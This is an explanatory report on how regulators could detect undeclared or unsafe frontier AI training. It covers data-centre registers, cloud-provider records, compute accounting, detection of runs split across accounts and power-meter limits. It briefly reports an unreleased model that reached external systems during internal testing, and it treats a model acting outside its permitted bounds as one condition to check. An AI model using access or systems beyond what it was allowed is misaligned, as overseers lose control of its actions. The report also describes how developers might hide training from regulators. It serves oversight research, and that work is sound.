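# How national regulators could detect unsafe frontier AI training by monitoring data centres

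## What would a regulator look for, and why in data centres?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced systems of its day. Companies build these models in data centres, where thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months. The chips draw a great deal of power, give off heat and pass large volumes of data to one another. Researchers have recently studied whether governments could use these physical traces to oversee the models' development. Whether they could depends on what measurements of a building and its chips reveal about the work inside, and on what a government decides to treat as unsafe.

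### Training, inference and the firms involved

An AI model consists largely of parameters, a great many numbers arranged in a fixed structure, which training adjusts. In pretraining, chips run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. They repeat this step for weeks. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a piece of software. A scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the chips adjust the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers often give the model tools for these tasks, such as the ability to run code, so a model can affect other computers before anyone has released it. A training run is this whole continuous computation, from pretraining through reinforcement learning.

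Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs, as when a chatbot answers a question. It does not change the model's parameters. It uses the same accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs) as training, often in the same buildings. A training run takes far more computation than a single answer, but models produce a great many answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that inference accounted for most AI computation. Heavy use of a data centre is therefore not evidence that it is training a model.

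Computation is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers), and its rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, an older accelerator rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Five thousand A100s running at full rated speed would take between ten and eleven weeks to reach it, and longer in practice, since chips rarely sustain that speed.

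The developer trains the model, the compute provider rents out the chips, and the operator runs the building. One company may fill all three roles. Google and Meta own enough computing capacity for frontier training, but most developers rent theirs from a handful of very large cloud companies, as Sastry and colleagues describe. The arrangement determines who holds which records. A provider that bills by the hour knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, but may know little about what the customer was computing.

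### Five conditions a regulator could check

No instrument measures whether a model will turn out to be harmful. Many properties of frontier models are hard to verify even for their own developers, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief of 2025. A regulator therefore needs a narrower meaning of "unsafe": training that breaks a safety condition which the regulator can state beforehand and check. Five such conditions are:

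- a run above a compute threshold that nobody declared;
- a run larger than the developer declared;
- a run that continues during a pause or after a stop order;
- a run without the safeguards that the rules require;
- a run in which the model acts outside its permitted bounds, for example by entering computer systems it has no permission to use.

The conditions about size depend on developers having a duty to declare their training runs. Under a scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, developers would notify their government before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would check the notification before granting access to large amounts of computing. If the regulator then found a run of that size without a notification, the developer would have broken the rule, whatever the resulting model was like. Understating a run's size matters because it could let the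 developer avoid duties that apply above a threshold. Governments have so far taken the figures largely on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the European, American and British approaches and found that none had an independent technical means of checking the computation that developers report.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes halts among the rules that governments might want to verify. Under a halt, a developer would not develop a model further while it posed unmanageable security risks. Companies have already announced their own pauses. For example, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). To confirm such a pause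 from outside, a regulator would have to establish that one job had stopped while inference and other training continued, perhaps in the same building, which is much harder than establishing that a data hall is idle.

Required safeguards might concern a model's structure, its training data or the code that trains it. Requiring them has an effect only if the rules cover training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which describes how the company manages severe risks under Californian and EU law, applies its assessment and mitigation processes to externally deployed models, but to internal models only in some cases. It may therefore not cover a training run whose model never leaves the company. Permitted bounds matter most in reinforcement learning, where the model has tools. OpenAI's August announcement followed an episode in which an unreleased model reached external systems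 during internal testing.

### Scale and danger

Training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) pointed out that the two differ at most in their code and data, and that even someone who knows the facility's location would find "no easily-observable difference" between them. Physical signals show how much computing a facility does and when.

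The signals do not quite prove that a data centre is training AI. Synchronised training alternates about once a second between computing, when the chips draw more power, and exchanging results, when they draw less. This rhythm, called the iteration cadence, can appear in the power draw of a whole facility. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding it, but states that the method detects a periodic schedule and that other work with a similar cycle also triggers it.

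A regulator needs something to compare a measurement with before it can treat the measurement as suspicious. It can use the declared workload, which is what the operator or developer has said the chips are doing. Kimpson and colleagues tested this approach on simulated power data. Their test assumes that the facility is running inference, as declared, and checks whether the readings fit a large training run better. A positive result is evidence against the declaration, but not evidence of what the model can do. The regulator can also compare the measurement with a rule. For example, a pattern of activity that was previously unremarkable becomes evidence of a violation once a stop order takes effect. If neither comparison is available, the regulator can compare the site with its own past. A measurement that doesn't fit the declared workload or the site's normal pattern is an anomaly, which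 gives the regulator a reason to ask questions, though the explanation may well be innocent.

Suppose two developers rent identical data centre halls and train models of the same design on the same quantity of text. The law requires both to remove material on dangerous biology from the training data. One developer replaces it with harmless text, while the other leaves it in. Apart from random variation, the two halls draw the same power throughout training, because the chips perform the same arithmetic whatever the words mean.

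Training runs of the same size can produce models that differ in a property a safety rule would target, such as knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes several language models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The researchers trained the baseline model on unfiltered text. For other models, they first removed documents likely to contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models did substantially worse on questions about such knowledge but no worse on unrelated subjects. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation that training took, so a regulator could hardly have told the filtered runs from the unfiltered one by their total computation. The baseline model was not itself the kind of danger a regulator has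 in mind, since it was small and the questions tested factual knowledge, which is some way from the ability to make a weapon.

If both developers in the imaginary case filter their data but only one has declared its run, a meter still gives the same readings in both halls, but the regulator can find the violation from those readings and its own files alone. Physical monitoring therefore suits runs that are undeclared, oversized or forbidden, because those conditions concern amounts and dates. Evidence of a missing safeguard is found in datasets, code and what staff know. A model that leaves its permitted bounds is an intermediate case, because the traffic it sends out of the building is a physical signal, but the regulator needs the list of permitted connections to tell that anything is wrong.

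### The case for watching computation, and the main objection

Shavit proposed a complete system for such oversight in 2023. Firmware on the accelerators would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters, and the developer would keep a transcript of the run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the training described in the transcript would have produced the saved snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Because the transcript covers the training data, regulators could in principle also use the system to enforce rules about content, which they cannot do with power readings. However, the system relies on secure functions inside every chip, and many of the chips that companies had already bought lacked them.

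A year later Sastry and colleagues made a more general argument, with options ranging from compulsory reports by cloud companies to privacy-preserving monitoring of workloads. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, a 2024 summary of their work, records that the nineteen authors regarded these suggestions as "exploratory". They argue that computation is easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which anyone can copy and pass on. Computation is detectable because large-scale training needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power in one place. It is excludable because whoever holds the chips can refuse to let someone use them, and quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. They add that very few firms make advanced chips, which gives governments a small number of places to start.

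Excludability becomes useful to a national regulator late, when it has issued a stop order and needs a machine that somebody can switch off. Quantifiability helps earlier. Heim and Koessler observe that a developer can estimate the computation for a run before it begins, when there is no model yet to test. They also note that the amount of computation rises with cost, so a threshold spares small firms.

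The main objection is that the amount of computation is only a proxy for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that computation is an imperfect guide to a model's capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect guide to the harm it may do. It concludes that compute thresholds should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, accept that some very large models may be harmless and some small ones dangerous. The link between computation and capability is also weakening as developers get more capability out of each FLOP. Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs, made an industry version of the argument in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, which asked for mandatory national safety rules in the United States that would be "capability-based".

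This is a good argument against treating size as a measure of danger, but a weaker one against using size to decide where to look. Heim and Koessler treat thresholds as an "initial filter" that the regulator uses to pick out training runs. Tests of the model then determine what the developer has to do. A capability-based law would still need that first step, because a regulator cannot test a model it does not know about. However, a filter by size misses every dangerous model below the threshold, and better meters would not change that.

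Detectability can also be disputed. Ansari considers Mueller's argument the strongest sceptical position. Mueller argues that AI computation is simply distributed computing, so governing it would require control over all distributed computing. The strength of this argument depends on whether frontier training stays in large, tightly connected clusters. If developers learn to spread it across many ordinary sites, there will be less to detect at each one.

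### A regulator at home and an inspector abroad

Much of the research on monitoring AI training addresses a harder problem than the one a national regulator faces. Baker and colleagues designed their proposals to work against states that would use the whole apparatus of government to conceal violations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board explains that monitoring hardware used between such rivals would have to detect and respond to tampering, and that several countries would have to audit it before any of them could trust that it had no back door. Ansari finds that the tools treaties need most, such as on-chip counters and cryptographic proof of how a model was produced, are also the least mature. He cites an estimate that the on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and a further four years to become widespread enough.

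Shavit notes that governments can require domestic companies to keep records that prove their compliance, as they already do for financial transactions, and can impose civil and criminal penalties on those that break the rules. Cloud providers already collect data such as chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing and other purposes of their own. Ansari rates this data as a strong fit for domestic regulation but of limited use for verifying a treaty. A state that is hiding a treaty violation may control the company that supplies the records, whereas a company that falsifies records for its own country's regulator risks prosecution.

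Employees are also in a different position under national regulation than under an international agreement. A large training run involves many people, and some of them will know whether a safeguard was in place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) envisages asylum guarantees for whistleblowers, reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and interviews in neutral places. A national authority with suitable powers can summon staff to answer questions, and a statute can protect them from dismissal if they come forward. Staff may still not tell the truth. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of both whistleblower programmes and interviews as unclear, since it depends on how many people take part in the concealment, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

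These powers lower the standard a physical measurement has to meet. A treaty inspector may have little evidence besides sensor readings, so the readings have to be convincing on their own. A national regulator can use an odd reading as grounds for demanding that week's job records. If the operator declared inference but the records show training, the false declaration can itself be an offence, even if no one ever establishes what the model could do.

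The regulator has this advantage only within its own country, and the advantage is smaller when a developer uses its own data centre instead of renting from a compute provider. Ansari points out that data from cloud companies do not cover computing that a developer does on its own premises. The regulator then has no outside firm's bills to check against the developer's account, so an independent measurement of the building is more valuable.

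## How would a regulator know which sites and customers to watch?

A regulator needs to know which sites exist, how much computing each could do and who uses them. The largest sites are conspicuous. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle as the biggest operating site in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of capacity for computing equipment. Colossus 2 had 946 MW and OpenAI Stargate Abilene 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is due to reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

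Epoch AI estimates these figures from outside the sites, and about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is accurate enough to tell a giant site from an ordinary one, but not to establish which of the top three is largest. A regulator would also have to find unannounced sites and learn which developers are using the chips.

### Declarations and the size test

The simplest way to build a register is to make operators declare their sites. The United States adopted such a rule in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), firms had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster (a group of linked computers that can work on one task) that had networking above 100 gigabits per second and could perform more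 than 10²⁰ operations per second.

Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator when the order appeared, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. The size test then works out as:

10²⁰ operations per second ÷ 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip = 100,000 chips

But chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the H100 a speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. At that speed, about 50,500 chips would meet the test. A regulator that copied the test would have to specify the number format, or an operator with 70,000 chips could argue that it had nothing to declare.

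The networking condition narrows the list to sites suited to training. Slow links would delay a large training run because chips would have to wait for one another's results, but the same chips could still handle inference. The test identifies sites where a large training run is possible, though a cluster that meets both conditions may be used only for inference.

A register also needs a rule for what counts as one site. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or operator and are within about 10 kilometres of each other, whether or not a network connects them. But the network matters more than the distance when assessing training capacity.

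The American limit was high enough that a developer could have carried out a reportable training run in a cluster that nobody had to report. The order required developers to report runs of 10²⁶ operations, which Heim and colleagues estimate would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, those chips supply 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is below the limit for reporting a cluster. On the same assumptions, 6,000 chips could complete a run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. A European regulator that wanted to list every site capable of that would have to set its limit at about a seventeenth of the American one.

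Heim and colleagues accept that the test would miss some clusters capable of frontier training, but consider it useful for identifying the main firms. In Epoch AI's table of record-holding sites, Colossus 1 was the first to reach the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, in September 2024, almost a year after the order. The record has since doubled about every seven months, so a fixed limit covers more sites each year.

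### Records from other sources

An operator that wants to hide a site will not declare it, so the regulator needs records from someone else, some of which exist before the site opens. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a regulator that relies on signs of construction can expect at most that much warning.

American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, because their backup diesel generators pollute the air. The application lists the generators and often gives the address, the owner and the planned number of buildings. Operators often install enough backup to cover a site's peak demand, so the permit also gives a rough idea of the site's size. This is less reliable for the largest AI sites, which Epoch AI finds are increasingly installing much less backup. Permits also record plans that can change,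 as when work on the second phase of Fairwater paused in January 2025.

Some local governments do not publish permits online, and developers often want their deals kept secret. MLex's *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* reports that lawmakers in more than a dozen states have introduced bills to stop officials from signing non-disclosure agreements. According to the AI Now Institute, Tucson, Arizona, requires all documents about a data centre project to be public 90 days before any public meeting. A national regulator would do better to have local authorities send it the permit applications directly.

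**Grid-connection requests.** A utility learns a site's location and how much power it wants from the request to connect, before any chip is running. Utilities can recognise requests from data centres. For example, the electricity company AEP Ohio had a moratorium on connecting new data centres until July 2025, according to the AI Now Institute.

Some sites now generate their own electricity, however. The Institute for Energy Research's *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh* cites a count by the data firm Cleanview of at least 46 such data centres, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts. That averages 1.2 gigawatts each, more than Epoch AI's estimate for the largest site now operating, so much of this capacity has presumably not been built yet. A site with its own gas turbines could still start operating before it appeared in any grid-connection record. The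 regulator could also look for such sites through the air-quality permits their turbines would need. Epoch AI expects almost all of them to connect to the grid eventually.

**Satellite and thermal images** let a regulator find data centres without relying on anyone's paperwork. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free, frequent images from the Sentinel-2 satellite show when builders clear land and put on roofs. Commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better show individual cooling fans. Epoch AI uses the number and size of these fans to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw.

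Analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit document. The method fails when analysts misidentify the type of cooling. At Fairwater, they first mistook the condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. A standard Amazon data centre can house tens of thousands of accelerators but has no obvious fans outside.

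Thermal images, which Epoch AI sometimes takes with drones, help establish when a site starts operating. Ansari adds that infrared sensing can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. However, thermal images don't show what kind of computing a site is doing or who the customer is.

**Chip sales.** Sales records show who bought accelerators, and how many of each type. Epoch AI assumes that chips go into service about three months after they are sold, so a regulator that saw the records promptly would know about the chips before they were running. Chips are harder to track after the sale. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, note that controls on physical chips extend only to the first sale. They were surprised that Singapore had accounted for 15% of Nvidia's revenue in a recent quarter, but revenue figures alone cannot show where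 the chips are being used.

Heim and colleagues discuss a chip registry that would make firms report sales and later transfers. It would also have to cover chips that a company designs for its own use, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Google makes no sale when it installs a TPU in its own data centre, so the registry would need to count deliveries from the factory.

**Energy reporting.** Annual energy returns cover many more sites, but they arrive late. In the EU, data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity must report their owner, operator, location, installed power, data traffic and energy use by 15 May each year, according to *Too Big to Ignore*, a guide by the law firm Travers Smith. Each return covers the previous year, so if a site opened in January and trained a model that spring, its first return could arrive more than a year after training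 began.

The United States has no equivalent yet. In November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of data centres of 1 MW or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 1,400 responses a year, each taking roughly 8.7 hours. *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, reports that the EIA told senators in April that it planned to make a survey mandatory. The November notice leaves unclear whether the proposed survey would be mandatory, and the form still needs approval. The EIA would publish only aggregate figures, so the survey would not by itself give an AI regulator a list of sites.

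These records are more useful together because the regulator can compare their totals. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that the sites in its database held 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. It derives the world total from chip sales. A regulator could make the same comparison for its own country by subtracting the chips at known sites from the chips delivered there. Some of the remainder would be in storage, in small data centres or abroad, but it would also include any large undeclared cluster. Epoch AI has no legal powers and deliberately omits most older and smaller sites, so a regulator that could demand documents should be able to cover more.

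### What compute providers could report

Even a complete register of sites would often lack the developer's name. Epoch AI notes that the rental arrangement for a particular data centre is often secret. The compute provider bills the developer, so it knows the name.

Heim and colleagues propose that providers act as intermediaries between developers and regulators, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. A provider would check who its large customers are, record their use, compare it with what they declared, and restrict access when the rules required it. Few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, so the checks could be thorough without affecting most of the provider's business.

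Ansari describes identity checks that cover a customer's key personnel, its stated purpose and its beneficial owner, meaning whoever ultimately owns or controls it. The owner matters because a newly formed company might be renting chips for a developer that is already under a stop order. The regulator can compare the stated purpose with later measurements of the workload. For higher-risk customers, Heim and colleagues suggest enhanced due diligence, a banking practice that can include commissioning intelligence reports on a customer or its owners. Executive Order 14110 concentrated these checks on foreign customers. Heim and colleagues argued for extending them to domestic developers of frontier models, since they could also produce a dangerous model.

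Most of the records for such a scheme already exist. Heim and colleagues read providers' privacy policies and other public material, and interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They distinguished five kinds of data:

| Data | Do providers hold it already? | Could a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes, for billing and other business purposes | Much of it, potentially |
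| Types and numbers of chips rented, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power use and network traffic within the cluster | Yes, for maintenance and monitoring the service | To some extent, probably with a loss of performance |
| How heavily each chip and its memory are working | Some providers do | To some extent, probably with a loss of performance |
| Code, training data and settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

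The billing records are the strongest evidence in the table, because the provider is counting the use of its own machines. A run on 60,000 chips for 90 days would appear as about 130 million chip-hours, which few customers could explain as routine. Unlike the bill, records of the cluster's layout show whether the chips had the connections to work on one job or were in separate groups. Providers also meter data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes charge for it, and those records can indicate whether machines elsewhere took part.

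The provider does not have to pass all of this on. Heim and colleagues would let it keep most records and release them in response to a legal demand, but regulators might require automatic reports of large training runs. They also raise the option of reporting only when the provider has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That protects customers' confidentiality, but leaves the decision to a company that may be earning tens or hundreds of millions of dollars from the customer.

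A fixed trigger would leave less to the provider's discretion. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at certain fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at data or code. Heim and Egan would also have providers share information about customers approaching the threshold, to catch those who split their computing across several firms to stay below it.

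### When the developer owns the data centre

These reports are most useful when the provider has no stake in the developer's success, but often it does. Google trains models in data centres it builds for itself. Colossus 2, the second-largest operating site in Epoch AI's ranking, belongs to SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models. Meta's Hyperion site is due to reach 1,632 MW in 2028. At such sites, the developer keeps the only detailed records of use.

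Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing that a developer supplies to itself, so that it could not avoid them by calling the use internal. The developer would have to keep records and file reports as if it were its own customer. This would remove the legal exemption, but the regulator would still depend on the developer to report truthfully.

Separate ownership does not always solve the problem. Heim and colleagues point to the financial ties between Amazon and Anthropic and between Microsoft and OpenAI, and warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where both companies profit from rapid progress. New Carlisle, the largest site in the ranking, is an Amazon and Anthropic project. At Colossus 1, however, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic, a competitor, as the user. SpaceXAI has less reason to conceal a violation there, although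 a regulator might want to check a rival's accusation before acting on it.

Other companies that deal with the site could supply part of the missing evidence. The chip supplier knows how many accelerators it delivered, and the utility knows how much electricity it sold. To compare the two, the regulator could use Epoch AI's method, which multiplies the number of chips by the power each chip's server draws and adds 14% for other computing equipment. If the site uses far more power than its declared chips and cooling can account for, the declaration may be incomplete. Estimates from satellite images are typically off by up to a factor of 1.4, so they would probably miss a 20% understatement but could expose a site with twice its declared capacity. The utility's meter readings are more precise and therefore worth obtaining. For a site that generates its own power, the regulator would need readings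 from the generators or records of fuel deliveries.

Records of deliveries and electricity sales don't show how the developer divided its chips between training and inference. To learn that, the regulator needs access to the developer's job records and a way to check whether they are false. Heim and colleagues recommend spot checks, investigations and a whistleblower scheme. They also suggest licensing compute providers as governments license operators of critical infrastructure, which would let a regulator threaten to withdraw a company's licence if it filed false reports.

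In the longer term they favour rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, possibly through competition law. Requiring Google to separate its data centres from its model development would create a provider independent of the developer, but it would be a far greater intervention than inspecting the existing company's records. Regulators could start making unannounced checks of job records, and comparing them with chip deliveries and metered electricity, without breaking up any company.

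## Can a regulator check how much computing a run used?

With the right records, a regulator can work out the size of a training run by multiplying four numbers:

computation = number of chips × time × peak rate per chip × utilisation

A chip's peak rate is the fastest it can calculate, according to its manufacturer. Utilisation is the share of that rate which the chips achieve in practice. They fall short because they have to wait for data from memory, and because some calculations cannot start until others finish. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts typical utilisation in language-model training at 20% to 60%.

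Take a cluster of 100,000 chips with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, roughly that of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, a day's work comes to:

100,000 chips × 86,400 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The cluster would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 3 days and the revoked US executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days.

Billing records give the number of chips and the hours, and a data sheet gives the peak rate. Utilisation is harder to establish, and any error in it changes the result in proportion:

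| Utilisation | FLOP per day | Days to 10²⁵ | Days to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 | 58 |
| 40% | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 | 29 |
| 60% | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 | 19 |

A regulator that assumed 40% utilisation when the true figure was 60% would estimate a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes an audit of this kind for every cloud customer, using a default utilisation where the provider has not measured it. A default of 60% would rarely underestimate a run's computing, but the estimate would be three times the true figure for a developer whose chips ran at only 20%.

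If the records leave the number format unclear, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the shortest one in use, which has the highest peak rate. Again, the regulator would be more likely to overstate the computing a run used than to miss a run.

A second estimate uses the model's size and the amount of training data. For each token of training data, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out corrections to the parameters. A run therefore takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed calculation that allows for long texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

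Erben and colleagues would make developers report both estimates so that regulators could compare them and catch gross errors. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two when someone had to guess part of the information. If a developer used 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and declared half of it, the declared figure would be just under the EU threshold and still within that margin. The developer also supplies the figures for both estimates, so the regulator needs at least one number from somebody else, such as the compute provider's count of chip-hours.

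Chip logs also include work that may not legally count as part of the run. Erben and colleagues, for example, would leave out abandoned experiments because they did not shape the final model. The logged total is therefore an upper limit on the computing the run used. If all of a customer's computing in a year adds up to less than the threshold, none of its runs that year can have crossed it.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

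The formula only checks a run the regulator already knows about. To look for an undeclared one, the regulator can take all the hours the site's chips had available and subtract the hours that declared jobs account for, a method researchers call compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the ideal result, in which the verified jobs add up to the data centre's total capacity, with idle chips verified as idle. Any hours that neither verified jobs nor verified idle time accounts for are an anomaly.

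Baker and colleagues convert a declared job into hours by turning the formula round:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

A regulator would deliberately assume high utilisation. The higher the assumed figure, the fewer hours a declared job can account for, so an operator cannot use one inefficient job to cover hours spent on something else.

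This precaution can make an honest developer appear to have had enough spare computing for a hidden run. The 100,000-chip cluster has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose its developer truthfully declares a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, during which the chips ran at 40%. The run used 69.4 million chip-hours, leaving 2.6 million. A regulator that assumes 60% would calculate that the run used only 46.3 million, leaving 25.7 million, which is enough for a hidden run more than five times the EU threshold.

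The regulator therefore has to find out the utilisation of large jobs, from the provider's records where these exist. It could also re-run part of a declared job on chips it trusts, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes as a way to confirm that the job took place. If those chips are similar to the ones the job used, the re-run would also indicate how long the job should have taken.

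The smaller the run a regulator wants to rule out, the more complete the accounts must be. At 60% utilisation, a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 46 million chip-hours, or 64% of the month's total, which is too much to be explained by record-keeping errors. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 4.6 million, so the regulator would have to account for about 94% of the hours to exclude it. If the developer spread that smaller run over 18 months, it would take up about 0.35% of the cluster's time, and ordinary gaps in the records could easily be larger than that.

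Such gaps can have innocent causes. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, according to Erben and colleagues. They suggest that regulators accept average figures for the whole cluster because logs from every chip would be unmanageable. The accounts also cover only the sites on the regulator's register, so they would not reveal an undeclared building.

### Runs split into smaller jobs

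A developer might keep each job below the threshold by splitting a large run among several accounts or providers. This is called compute structuring, after "structuring", the practice of breaking up bank deposits to avoid a reporting limit. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), a paper for the AI conference AAAI, examines how providers could detect it.

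They make five assumptions:

- fewer than ten providers can host frontier training;
- those providers record each job's chips, duration, network traffic and energy use, without looking at code or data;
- they verify who their customers are;
- they report large jobs to one another or to a central body, possibly under customer numbers instead of names;
- a developer wants its model within about 18 months, since a model that took three years or more would be out of date.

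Providers already do much of what the second and third assumptions require. The fourth is only partly met, and it matters most when a developer splits a run across several providers, because none of them can calculate the run's total computing from its own records.

The detection method has two stages. In the first, a program sorts each customer's jobs. If the customer has declared a job as training, the program accepts that. Otherwise it compares three quantities with preset limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as potential training. Seferis and Fist set the limit on total operations at 10²⁴, far below the legal threshold of 10²⁶, so that the program still flags the pieces of a divided run.

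In the second stage, the program adds up the computing used by jobs that followed one another, then by jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged large amounts of data, and then by combinations of the two. It refers the customer for inspection if a total reaches the legal threshold, or if the jobs' combined speed is high enough to finish a frontier run within three or four years.

Seferis and Fist used reasoning, without experiments, to test the method against three groups of scenarios: jobs run in sequence, jobs run in parallel, and training disguised as other work. They report no detection rates. They conclude that the method would detect a run split into a sequence of jobs, because splitting does not change the total computation. They conclude that it would also detect disguised training, because a developer can add activity to a job but cannot remove the computation, speed and bandwidth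 that training needs.

Parallel jobs are harder to check. Copies of a model that train in different places normally exchange updates about as large as the model itself after every step. Researchers have cut that traffic about 500-fold, but in small experiments, with models of up to a billion parameters on four servers of eight chips each. According to Seferis and Fist, even a thousandfold cut would leave a frontier run with large, regular transfers that a provider could notice. They identify one scenario in which their method fails, where the parts of a model train almost independently and exchange almost no data.

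Their arithmetic is convincing, but it does not show how many innocent customers the program would refer. At 40% utilisation, about 2,600 chips of the kind in the earlier example could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in three years, and about 260 could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A popular chatbot needs more chips than that, and a job that exceeds any one of the three limits stays on the list. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections in order to miss fewer runs, arguing that few companies can afford frontier training. That is reasonable at 10²⁶, but at 10²⁵ the regulator would need a better way to tell training from inference before sending inspectors.

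Erben and colleagues point out that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The EU could therefore add up the computing used in a divided run only with help from foreign governments or from providers willing to share their records.

### Could an energy meter do the sum?

All these methods depend on a company's own records. An electricity meter on the supply to the chips would be more independent. Since every operation uses energy, a regulator might estimate the number of operations by dividing the total energy used by the energy each operation needs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how well this would work against an operator trying to hide computation.

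The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. In their model, the power a chip draws is:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is the power a chip draws regardless of the work it does, including leakage and cooling. The meter measures only total power, so many combinations of overhead and computing work fit the same reading.

Researchers measured how much the energy used per operation varies on Nvidia A100 chips. Number format made the largest difference, with the most energy-intensive format using 13.5 times as much as the least. The values being multiplied changed the energy by a factor of 1.88, because some values make more transistors switch than others. The location of the data on the chip changed it by only 4% in their test. Voltage, which rises and falls with the chip's clock speed, adds a factor of about 1.5, but the researchers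 estimated this from published physics because they could not control the clock. Altogether, the measured energy ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Even with the format fixed at 16 bits, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

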